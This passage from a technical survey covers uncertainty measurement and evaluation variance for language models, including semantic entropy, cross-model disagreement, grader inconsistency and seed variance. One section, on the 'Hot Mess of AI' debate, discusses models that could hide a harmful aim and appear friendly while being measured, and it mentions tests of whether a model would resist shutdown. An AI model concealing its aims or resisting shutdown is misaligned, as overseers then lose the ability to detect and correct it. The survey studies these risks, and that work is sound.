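Grünefeld's team uses only one checkpoint. It calculates how much a small change in each weight would change the probability of an output, then squares and adds these sensitivities. The method requires access to the weights and makes the simplifying assumption that all of them are equally and independently uncertain. Like the noise method, it covers only the immediate neighbourhood of one solution.

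### Comparing the text of different models

Testers who can see only text can compare models from different developers. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, did this with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from Google, IBM, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba. Their method scores how similar two answers are in meaning, from 0 to 1, and calculates

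own spread = 1 − average similarity between answers from the same model

total = 1 − average similarity between the model's answers and other models' answers

cross-model disagreement = total − own spread

On the bridge prompt, a model that always says 1931 has an own spread of 0. If half of the other models say 1932, the total is 0.5, and so is the disagreement. On the coin and house-number prompts, two answers match half the time whether or not they come from the same model. The own spread is then 0.5 and the disagreement is zero, the same pattern as with mutual information. (The published formula for the own spread also compares each answer with itself, which makes it slightly too low. With ten answers, the coin would get a disagreement of 0.05 instead of zero. The total does not have this problem.)

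The team compared drawing all ten samples per question from one model with drawing two from each of the five. The total score from five models predicted errors better, on average, in all ten sets of tasks. AUROC rose by 0.15 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and by 0.13 on German-to-English translation. On short factual questions, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models are now old, and the gain for Claude is small.

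The disagreement term was most useful where a single model looked most certain. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest own spread, wrong answers had clearly higher cross-model disagreement than right ones, as in the bridge example. Disagreement alone was often a worse guide than own spread, and adding it to own spread did not always help. If the models answered only the 80% of questions with the lowest uncertainty, using the total instead of own spread raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 66.2% to 69.2% but lowered it on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 75.0% to 73.0%.

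Cross-model disagreement works best when there is one right answer that most of the models can give. Two good summaries of an article can differ a great deal, and the method did poorly on a summarisation test. It can also fail when only one model answers correctly, because the others' wrong answers make the right one look doubtful. Models trained on similar web text may also make the same error, and their agreement then makes the wrong answer look reliable.

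Using several comparable models takes little extra work for someone who already has access to them, since no training is needed. But the models differ in their data, design and later training as well as in their weights, so Hamidieh and colleagues describe what they measure as uncertainty in the choice of model, which is broader than uncertainty about which weights one training set supports.

### Separating shared ignorance from chance

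None of these comparisons separates the house number from the coin, but two other methods might. One is to ask the same model again with an earlier answer included in the prompt. Telling the model that one fair toss came up heads should not change its prediction for the next toss, but telling it that someone answered "odd" for the house number may well change its next answer, which would suggest that it had little information about the number. This is no longer repeated sampling, because the prompt changes each time. Hamidieh and colleagues note that the method has helped mainly on questions with several right answers, with limited benefit on ordinary questions with one.

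The other idea is to examine the model's internal activity. Lin and colleagues cite work in which small classifiers used this activity to separate questions nobody could answer from questions a larger model could answer. The activity therefore contains information that the output probabilities do not show. However, for the larger public models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested, disagreement between models indicated missing knowledge better than such a classifier did.

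### The dispute over "aleatoric" and "epistemic"

In the usual definitions, such as those in Hüllermeier and Waegeman's *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), more information can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. A weather forecaster may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may estimate it at 20% from so little data that the estimate is unreliable.

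The best argument for keeping the distinction is that the two kinds of uncertainty call for different actions. Lin and colleagues point out that an agent should respond to an ambiguous request by asking what the user meant, and to a missing fact by looking it up or handing the decision to someone else. An agent can't choose between these responses from a single uncertainty score.

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, reply that the definitions of epistemic uncertainty in use contradict one another. Their simplest example has the same structure as the bridge prompt. After training, only two candidate models remain, and one gives an answer a 0% chance while the other gives it 100%. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between the models would say it is at its maximum. Those who define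 it by the number of plausible models would say it is close to its minimum, because only two remain. A third group would need more information, because they define it by how far the prompt lies from the training data.

The term "aleatoric" has a similar problem. A straight line fitted to curved data leaves errors that more data will not remove, so they are irreducible if the researcher considers only straight lines. Fitting a curve can reduce them. The same errors can therefore count as aleatoric or epistemic, depending on which models the researcher considers.

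Kirchhof and colleagues also cite tests in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999, so in practice they carried almost the same information. This is a good reason to distrust the estimators, but it is weaker evidence against the distinction itself, because poor measures of two different things can still be correlated. The team's more serious objection concerns conversations. The question "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" has different answers in different countries. The uncertainty is irreducible given those words alone, but a chatbot can remove it by asking which country the user means. The team still accepts that the terms are useful for conveying a rough idea and for choosing training data, but asks researchers to say exactly what they mean by them.

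Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, want to replace the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" but keep a split between reducible and irreducible uncertainty. They start from a decision and the loss from getting it wrong. Uncertainty is the loss that a person expects from the best available action, given current beliefs. If the loss is the squared error of a numerical prediction, this uncertainty is the variance. If the task is to give probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, it is the entropy. The reducible part is how much the expected loss would fall with unlimited new data from a stated source.

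This definition distinguishes the house number from the coin. If the new data include a visit to the house, the whole bit of uncertainty about its number is reducible, while the coin's bit remains. But nobody can calculate the reducible part from the models alone, because it depends on data that haven't been collected. In this framework, mutual information is only an estimate of the reducible part, and in the team's simulations the estimate could be far off when there was little data. Mutual information did better at predicting how much the next observation would reveal about the parameters, which may explain why it works well for choosing training examples.

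Nguyen-Hien and colleagues widen "epistemic" to cover any uncertainty that an available experiment can reduce, such as asking a clarifying question, retrieving a document or adding a new set of worked examples to the prompt. They calculate how much the entropy falls, on average, once the model has the extra context. If a model splits its answers to the Harry Potter question evenly between two dates, and naming the country always leads it to settle on one, the reducible uncertainty is 1 bit. A tester can measure this with one checkpoint, but only by changing the prompt, and the result does not show how a model with other plausible weights would answer.

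Their best argument is that current labels can mislead people about what to do. They criticise a method that measures how much clarification reduces uncertainty, because the result is labelled aleatoric, the word for uncertainty that nothing can reduce. They admit that their own approach requires someone to think of each possible source of uncertainty before testing it.

These definitions change which rows in the table of three prompts count as epistemic, but not the numbers in them. A researcher can therefore avoid the word with little loss by stating what is unknown and what would reduce the uncertainty. This also applies to evaluation papers. The "epistemic" uncertainty that Zhou and colleagues report comes from the limited number of benchmark problems, and adding problems would not show how another plausible set of weights would answer any of them.

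## Whether varied answers reveal what a model does not know

People without an answer key often look for likely errors by sampling the same prompt several times and checking whether the answers disagree. Disagreement can predict errors because a model that has not learned a fact often guesses, and its guesses differ from one sample to the next. It does not measure parameter uncertainty, because samples from one checkpoint cannot show how the model would answer with other plausible weights.

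This approach would flag two of the three prompts in the previous section, the house number and the fair coin. It would miss the bridge prompt because each model always gave the same year.

### Semantic entropy

*Semantic entropy* measures how widely the samples spread over different meanings, so two wordings of the same answer don't count as a disagreement. Suppose a tester samples ten answers to a question about where a minor composer was born. Six name Vienna, in wordings such as "Vienna, Austria" and "She was born in Vienna", three name Prague, and one names Budapest.

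The next step is to group the answers by meaning. As *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) describes, a second language model compares the answers in pairs, and two answers belong together if each implies the other. That gives three groups, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy over the groups is

H = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 1.30 bits

Ten answers that all named Vienna would have a semantic entropy of zero, even if each was worded differently. If the tester compared the raw texts instead, the ten wordings would give an entropy of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The tester chooses a threshold for semantic entropy and checks or withholds any answer above it. When token probabilities are available, another version of the method uses them to weight the groups of answers with the same meaning.

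Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues used it in a 2024 *Nature* study to detect hallucinations (plausible but false statements). According to *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026), semantic entropy detected errors well across tasks and on unfamiliar prompts. It is still in wide use, and *probly*, a November 2026 paper about a software library for measuring uncertainty, lists it as a state-of-the-art method for language models.

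Grouping works best on short answers. When Llama 3.1 8B answered questions from the reading test SQuAD, *Beyond Semantic Entropy* found a correlation of 0.83 between average answer length and the number of groups. If ten long answers all land in separate groups, the count-based entropy is 3.32 bits whatever the question, so it can't separate good answers from bad ones. Grouping can also count two compatible answers as a disagreement when one is more detailed than the other. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) gives the example of "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century", where the first implies the second but the second doesn't imply the first.

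Researchers also disagree about what kind of uncertainty semantic entropy measures. *probly* treats it as total uncertainty, *Semantic Energy* (2025) treats it as purely aleatoric, and *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* discusses it as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. With a single checkpoint, total and aleatoric uncertainty are equal. The epistemic label fits only when the answers vary because the model lacks knowledge.

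### How often disagreement means an error

Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, tested a simpler measure, *answer instability*. They extracted the final answer from each sample, such as a number or an option letter, and calculated the entropy of those answers, so they didn't need a second model to compare meanings. They gave 130 prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, making 520 prompt-model pairs. The prompts were 50 school maths problems, 50 multiple-choice questions and 30 instructions with a fixed constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits. Each model answered each prompt five times at temperature 0.7, and its most common answer counted as its overall answer.

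| Five samples | Pairs | Wrong final answers |
|---|---|---|
| All agree | 421 | 40 (9.5%) |
| Some disagree | 99 | 61 (61.6%) |

Keeping only the answers on which all five samples agreed would have raised accuracy from 80.6% to 90.5%, but left 19% of the prompts unanswered. All five samples also agreed on 40 of the 101 errors, so no agreement threshold could have caught those.

Disagreement predicted errors far better on the constraint prompts (AUROC 0.963) than on maths (0.680) or multiple choice (0.656). The high figure is less useful than it looks, because the "answer" on those prompts was a program's verdict on whether the output met the constraint. Anyone who can run that program can check the output directly, without an uncertainty score.

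The team found no measurable benefit from semantic entropy over their own measure, answer instability. This provides little evidence about open-ended questions, because their version of semantic entropy grouped answers by exact match and, as they acknowledge, was functionally equivalent to answer instability on these tasks.

Having the models redo the 99 unstable cases with step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy to 92.3%, which means the second attempt must have corrected all 61 errors in those cases. Redoing all 520 cases raised accuracy to 100%. Both results are hard to believe, since GPT-4o mini had answered only 60% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. They are therefore weak evidence of how much redoing cases this way would help elsewhere.

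### Missing knowledge, ambiguity and many right answers

A model's answers can vary without any gap in its knowledge. Suppose someone repeatedly asks a model to name an animal that lives in the desert, and it names eight such animals equally often. The semantic entropy is 3 bits, although every answer is correct.

In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters using 539 sets of three related questions, which GPT-5 drafted and human annotators checked. One question in each set had a single right answer. Another had several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third left out a necessary detail, as in "When was that building constructed?", so the only correct response was to ask for clarification.

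The team tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1. They discarded up to 75% of the answers, starting with those with the highest uncertainty, and recorded how much the quality of the remaining answers improved. A score of 1 means the measure ranked the answers perfectly, and 0 means it did no better than discarding them at random. The table shows the average scores of five of the measures.

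| Measure | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus ambiguous questions | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Probability of one answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Number of groups | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 | 0.308 |

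(Semantic density measures how much of the probability lies on answers close in meaning to the model's greedy answer.)

All 16 measures did worse when missing knowledge was not the only source of uncertainty. Semantic entropy came sixth on questions with one right answer, first on those with several, and a close second on the full mixture. The questions with several right answers were not harder, as the three smallest models answered 71% to 77% of them correctly, compared with 65% to 69% of the questions with one right answer.

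The probability of a single answer did almost as well as semantic entropy in every column, and it requires no repeated sampling. For short factual answers, a tester with access to token probabilities may therefore gain little from extra samples. Repeated sampling is more useful with the many commercial services that supply only text.

Ambiguous questions can cause the opposite problem to questions with several right answers, because some models settle on one interpretation and give the same answer every time. This consistency hides the ambiguity. The three smallest models asked for clarification on at most 3.5% of these questions, probably in part because the prompt told them to provide only the answer. Nearly every response to an ambiguous question therefore counted as an error. The results might differ for a chatbot told to ask when a request is unclear.

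*The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that information about whether a question was ambiguous improved error prediction for every model and uncertainty measure tested. Training a predictor that uses this information requires questions already labelled as ambiguous or clear. Taparia and colleagues instead vary the prompt, the weights and the random draws one at a time, and compute semantic entropy for each. They note that these sources of uncertainty overlap, since an ambiguous prompt can also make the random draws vary more.

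For agents, disagreement between final answers often comes too late to be a useful warning, because an agent may already have taken an irreversible action by the time several complete runs can be compared. Lin and colleagues call the uncertainty methods for single questions mature, but note that an agent's early mistake can affect every later step, and that tools and a changing environment add uncertainty from outside the model.

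### The same wrong answer every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that repeated sampling misses. For each question, they took one greedy answer and 15 samples at temperature 0.5, and called an error *self-consistent* if all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing. They tested error detectors on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using trivia and science questions.

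Semantic entropy detected errors that varied between samples with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, its AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54, about as good as guessing or worse. This is largely because a self-consistent error has, by definition, a count-based entropy of zero. No right answer can have a lower entropy, and the measure ranks right answers whose samples vary as more likely to be wrong than the errors.

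*Semantic Energy* reports that in some datasets, nearly half of the answers that a model repeated with the same meaning were wrong. Tan's team compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models got larger, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Disagreement between samples would therefore reveal a smaller share of a larger model's errors. These models date from 2024, and the trend may not hold for the much stronger models of 2026.

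Self-consistent errors seldom carry over to another model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made one. This difference can be used to improve a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts errors from a model's internal activity. A probe trained on one set of questions and tested on the other had an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.79 for self-consistent errors. Adding a second probe, which used another model's activity as that model read the same answer, raised this to between 0.79 and 0.88. The method requires access to both models' internals and a set of answers already marked right or wrong.

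Sometimes the answer key is wrong instead of the model. Zhang and colleagues looked for such cases in GSM8K, using their 50 answers per problem from Llama 3.1 70B. They selected problems on which the model matched the key at most 10% of the time but gave fairly consistent answers, allowing variation such as an 80/20 split between two answers. A manual review of the 18 selected problems found that eight (44.4%) had a wrong answer in the key or more than one valid reading.

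The team estimates that about 5% of GSM8K's labels are wrong, so 18 problems picked at random would typically include only one bad label. The method therefore saves a reviewer a lot of time. But at that error rate, the 1,319 problems would contain about 66 bad labels, and the method leaves most of them in place.

### Consistent and varying errors in "The Hot Mess of AI"

The difference between consistent and varying errors also matters in AI safety. A system that reliably pursues the wrong goal is a different danger from one that fails unpredictably, like a badly run factory. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a project from Anthropic's Fellows Program, used repeated samples to measure how much of a model's error is of each kind. They start from a standard identity in statistics:

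error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average output and the correct output, and variance is the scatter of its outputs around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the total variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model fails in the same way every time, and close to 1 if nearly all of its error comes from variance.

Statisticians usually take these averages over models retrained with different seeds or data. Hägele's team instead kept each model fixed and averaged over its samples. On multiple-choice tests, they also varied the worked examples in the prompt. Their results therefore measure variation in a fixed model's outputs and do not measure variance between training runs.

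With pass-or-fail scoring, a prompt with success probability p has a squared error of 1 − p, which splits into a bias² of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). For a whole benchmark with average score μ,

error-incoherence = W/(1 − μ)

On the invented benchmark of 100 prompts, the ratio is 0.10/0.40, or 25%. It would be zero if the checkpoint always solved 60 prompts and never solved the rest, and 60% if every prompt had a success probability of 0.6. The team scored software repairs similarly, by recording which unit tests each attempt passed. For multiple-choice questions, they used a related measure based on the models' probabilities for each option.

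The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, generally with at least 30 samples per question. The tests covered science, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about safety, such as whether a model would resist being shut down. Across the tests, error-incoherence was higher on questions with longer average reasoning.

Harder questions usually take longer, so the team also split each question's attempts into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence but similar accuracy. Comparing attempts at the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but it does not prove that long reasoning makes answers vary more. With any model, a short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one can lead to any of them.

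A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. In a test with 320 answers per question from o4-mini, averaging groups of E answers divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged, just as averaging K samples per prompt reduces W to W/K.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, consistency stayed about the same or fell with size, though the team calls that trend noisy. In a separate experiment, the team trained small models of different sizes to imitate a procedure for minimising a mathematical function. Bias fell much faster than variance as model size increased.

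### Objections and replies

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, RobertM (2026) objected that the paper's original term, "incoherence", suggested confused thinking, although the researchers had measured only the share of error due to variance. He also accused them of selective emphasis, because larger models were equally or more consistent in most of the experiments. One of the researchers agreed in the comments that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications. Hägele and colleagues changed the term to "error-incoherence" and now describe its relationship with model intelligence as "inconsistent". They call the finding about long tasks their most robust.

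More mistakes do not automatically mean that variance accounts for a larger share of the error. With pass-or-fail scoring, the error-incoherence of a single prompt equals its success probability, so if the success probability falls from 90% to 50%, the error-incoherence does too. The rise on longer tasks is therefore a real finding about how these models fail, though one commenter thought it was trivial because harder tasks naturally produce more mistakes.

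A high error-incoherence is not very reassuring. By the same arithmetic, a model that behaves well in 99% of runs and does the same harmful thing in the other 1% has an error-incoherence of 99%. RobertM made a similar point with a model whose variance is tiny and whose bias is even smaller. A researcher replied that such a model would be safer than a consistent one, because it would not keep pursuing a wrong goal across copies or over time. That is a good answer for plans that need many runs to work together, but a single bad run can also do serious damage.

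*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* raises the separate objection that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

The most important dispute is about models that hide a harmful aim, a possibility that RobertM argued the paper basically assumes away. The researcher replied that such a model would count as biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that nobody wanted. But a model that behaved well throughout the tests would add nothing to the measured bias. RobertM similarly told a commenter who defended the paper that deceptive models could look friendly while being measured. Even that commenter thought the paper should be presented as "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming.

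## Variation from wording, graders and training runs

Giving a model the same prompt many times keeps the wording, grader and checkpoint the same, so an error bar calculated from those repeats leaves out any difference that another wording, grader or training run would have made. If a strict grader takes five points off every model's score, the measured score will still be about five points too low after 10,000 samples per prompt, even though the error bar is tiny.

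Exam researchers address this kind of problem with *generalizability theory*, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book. A student's essay mark depends on the question and the marker as well as the student's ability. In a pilot study, several markers mark the same answers to the same questions. The researchers measure how much the marks vary when only the marker changes and when only the question changes, then work out how many markers and questions the real exam needs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies the method to tests of language models, with wording, temperature and grader as separate factors.

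### Adding shared choices to the variance formula

For the population target, the error from prompts and samples has a variance of (B + W/K)/N. If the score also has to hold for other wordings, graders and training runs, each of them adds a term:

variance = (B + W/K)/N + V_wording + V_grader + V_run

V_wording is the variance of the true average score across the wordings the tester might equally well have used. V_grader and V_run are the corresponding variances across graders and training runs. None of these three terms depends on N or K, because the choice of wording, grader or training run affects every answer in the test. Averaging over several wordings divides V_wording by the number of wordings, and the same goes for graders and training runs.

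"Wording" here means text that all the prompts share, such as the instructions around each question. The phrasing of a single question affects only that question, so B already includes its effect. Messing's full formula also has terms for combinations of sources of variation. More prompts reduce the terms that involve individual prompts or answers. For example, if a grader is harsh only on certain answers, its harsh and lenient verdicts partly cancel over a long test. More prompts do not reduce the other terms, such as the one for a grader that is harsher under one wording of its instructions.

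Suppose a benchmark has the same proportions of easy, uncertain and impossible prompts as the invented one, a tester takes five samples per prompt, and the average score has a standard deviation of 1 point between training runs. The tester wants to know the training recipe's average score but has only one checkpoint. The table shows what happens as the benchmark grows.

| Prompts | Error from prompts and samples, in points | Total error with the training run | Ordinary 95% intervals that contain the recipe's average |
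|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 88% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 53% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 19% |

With 100 prompts, ignoring variation between training runs hardly matters. With 10,000, the ordinary error bar is 0.4 points when it should be 1.1. Adding prompts only narrows the interval around the tested checkpoint's average, and that average is typically about a point away from the recipe's average. Another 90,000 prompts would reduce the total error only to 1.0 point, while testing five training runs on the original 10,000 would reduce it to about 0.6.

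### How much wording matters

The effect of wording can be very small or very large, depending largely on which changes count as rewording. Messing tested three models on 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using four wordings that kept the same task and answer format. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%. Together, the terms involving wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the estimated accuracy, while differences between questions accounted for about 80%.

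A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the length limit cut off many of the responses. Messing excluded it because it changed the answer format. Including it and marking the cut-off responses wrong would have raised the share due to wording to 70%. Messing also cites Sclar and colleagues (2024), who found that formatting alone changed accuracy by up to 76 points. Figures that large probably reflect whether a model's answer fits the expected format more than how well the model understands a paraphrase.

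For the same number of model calls, rewording questions can also reduce error more than repeating them. In a simulation with the MMLU results, Messing compared several ways of allocating a fixed number of calls. Asking each question three times in one wording gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan based on the variance estimates. That plan used its calls on new questions until all 200 had been asked, and then on new wordings. When the number of calls was large, it had about half the error of asking every question once in a single wording.

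Prompts had a larger effect in a test of creativity. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models to list uses for a plastic bottle. They gave each model ten prompts and sampled 100 responses to each prompt.

| Source of variance | Originality of the ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
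| Choice of model | 41% | 51% |
| Choice of prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Repeated samples of one prompt from one model | 11% | 34% |

(Most of the remaining variance came from prompts that suited some models better than others.)

For originality, averaging ten samples would shrink the 11% to about 1% and leave the 36% unchanged. But the 36% doesn't measure sensitivity to rewording, because five of the prompts used different strategies, such as giving the model a creative persona or telling it to avoid generic ideas, and only four made minor changes to the basic prompt, such as adding typing errors or reordering the information.

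Rewording the prompt between samples also makes variation in the answers a better predictor of errors. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, asked GPT-3.5 trivia questions in several wordings and measured how much its answers varied in meaning. With six samples of one wording, this variation predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.790. With one sample of each of six wordings, the AUROC was 0.849, higher than with 12 samples of a single wording (0.835). On a second set of questions, the gain from six wordings was smaller, from 0.668 to 0.696.

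A model may be confident about one phrasing of a prompt and uncertain about another, and sampling just one of them repeatedly can't reveal the difference. Paraphrasing clearly helped the chat version of Llama 2 but barely helped the base version, which had not been further trained to act as an assistant. These models are several years old, so the gain may be larger or smaller in current ones. Variation between paraphrases is not parameter uncertainty, because the weights stay the same, although Cox and colleagues call it "epistemic".

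An agent's scaffold plays a similar role to a prompt's wording, because it supplies the instructions and tools for every task. Messing reanalysed 22,198 runs from Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 17 models in six scaffolds, and found that a scaffold's effect varied between models with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The leaderboard's published intervals reflect only the variation between reruns of the same 89 tasks, and they did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Once the intervals also allowed for the choice of tasks and scaffold, they overlapped for all 16 pairs. The published intervals are still right for the few leaderboard readers who care only about those 89 tasks in that scaffold.

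### Graders that disagree with each other

A language model that judges whether a response is safe or well written can add more variance than any other part of the test, while a program that checks a number against an answer key adds almost none.

Messing had three model graders judge 141 responses from four chatbots to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences in the graders' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the final safety score. Their disagreements over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%, and differences in how the wording of the grading instructions affected each grader accounted for 12.4%. The combined share of these three sources stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out any one grader.

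The wording of the instructions by itself contributed less than 0.5%, as did chance differences between repeated verdicts. Verdicts varied when a grader judged the same response again, but averaging over the whole test almost removed that effect. Going from one grader and one wording to three of each would nearly halve the standard error but require nine times as many verdicts. Increasing the design to five wordings and eight repeats would reduce the error by only about another 5% and require 120 times as many verdicts as the original.

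Messing also simulated how using a single grader affects error bars. Three model graders scored 4,676 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. Each grader scored every pair with five wordings of the instructions, and Messing treated the average over all 15 combinations as the true value. He then repeatedly drew samples of pairs and used the scores from only one combination. With 100 pairs, the ordinary 95% intervals were reasonably accurate, but with 2,000 they contained the true value only 78% of the time. Intervals that included the variance from graders and wordings contained the true value at least 95% of the time.

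This simulation treats the panel's average opinion as the truth, and a panel can be wrong. But averaging also brought the verdicts closer to the human votes. When the graders scored each answer from 1 to 5, agreement with the voters rose from 67.0% for a single grader to 72.5% for the average.

Developers can also inflate their scores by exploiting the variance that comes from using a single grader and wording. Messing cites Singh and colleagues (2025), who documented 27 private versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before its launch, with a published score only for the best. In Messing's simulation, a developer who published only the best score from 27 equally good versions would gain 45 points on the site's rating scale from luck in the human votes. The gain would be 56 points if one model grader with one wording replaced the human voters. Messing projects that with as many votes per model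 as the site typically has at launch, the gain would fall to 10 points with human voters but only to 41 with the single grader. The single grader's gain falls less because its preferences affect every verdict, while differences between human voters average out as votes are added.

### Graders that disagree with themselves

Larsen's safety judge sometimes gave different verdicts on identical responses. Graders that compare two answers are even less consistent when the order of the answers is swapped. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had three graders compare 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The two verdicts contradicted each other for 25.3% of the pairs with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 76.2% with Llama 3 8B.

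These figures reflect both chance and a preference for a position, such as the first answer. Another of the team's results suggests that position matters more than chance, at least for the Qwen model. Over ten repeats of the full 9,750-pair test, that model's rate of contradictions had a standard deviation of only about 0.15 points. If every pair had been equally likely to produce a contradiction, chance alone would have given 0.4 to 0.5 points. The contradictions must therefore have occurred on largely the same pairs each time. Repeating the grading in the same order would do little about this, but averaging the verdicts from both orders would help.

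Human graders' verdicts are also an imperfect standard. Feng and colleagues found them inconsistent in about a third of comparisons on complex tasks.

### Training the same model again

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) published the early reference figures for training-run variance in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights, which are set by the seed. The table shows results from five of their benchmarks. The standard deviation across seeds is an average over 21 stages of training. The standard error is the usual one for the number of questions, calculated from the paper's 95% intervals.

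| Benchmark | Questions | Final average score | Standard deviation across seeds, in points | Standard error from the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 25.9% | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 3,610 | 16.4% | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.11 | 2.03 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.15 | 4.23 |

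The standard deviation between seeds was larger than the standard error on five of the 14 tests, including MMLU and Natural Questions. The team said the variation between seeds was generally well below the 95% interval, but they were comparing one standard deviation with 1.96 standard errors.

The MMLU figure is a poor guide to better models, because the models tested scored barely above the 25% expected from guessing. When they chose between the full answer texts instead of the letters A to D, their average score rose to 37.5% and the standard deviation across seeds fell to 0.22 points.

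Some of the variation between training seeds shrinks on longer tests. Two training runs may produce models that recall slightly different facts, and these differences mostly cancel over thousands of questions. Wang explains that another part may not shrink, because a training seed changes the weights used for every question, so many results can rise or fall together. The random numbers used in sampling, by contrast, affect each question separately.

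Wang tested pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. If each seed's effects were independent from question to question, about 5% of the pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level. More than 5% did on Natural Questions, and fewer did on HellaSwag. The figures from Madaan and colleagues fit this pattern, since scores varied between seeds by more than the standard error on Natural Questions and by less than half of it on HellaSwag. (Madaan supplied data for Wang's paper, so the two results may come from the same models.) An ordinary error bar can therefore understate or overstate training-run variance, which has to be measured for each benchmark.

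Repeating a large training run is usually too expensive, so Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, looked for a cheaper way to estimate how much scores vary between runs. They trained 1-billion-parameter models ten times with different starting weights and ten times with the data in a different order. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these runs also varied more at the end of a single run. The fit was close, with an R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order, where 1 would be perfect. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, scores spanned 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints of a run.

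A developer can measure these jumps in a single training run, and they are a good way to find out which benchmarks are noisy. However, a high correlation does not mean that the two kinds of noise are the same size, and the repeated runs were all of small models. The jumps also give no information about rare bad runs, like the outliers in *PolyPythias*.

The measure can help developers choose training data. Developers often train small models on several datasets and assume that the best dataset for those models will also be best for a large one. Heineman and colleagues tested this assumption with 25 datasets. The small models predicted the ranking of the larger ones better on benchmarks where the differences in score between models were large compared with the jumps in score between checkpoints.

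Averaging over checkpoints can make a comparison of two training runs much more precise, but it doesn't by itself show which training method is better. Wang used the 500 software-repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified to compare two runs that started from the same checkpoint. With one answer per task, the difference was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5. That is strong evidence that one run produced better checkpoints, but training again with a new seed could still reverse the order.

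### When each factor counts as error

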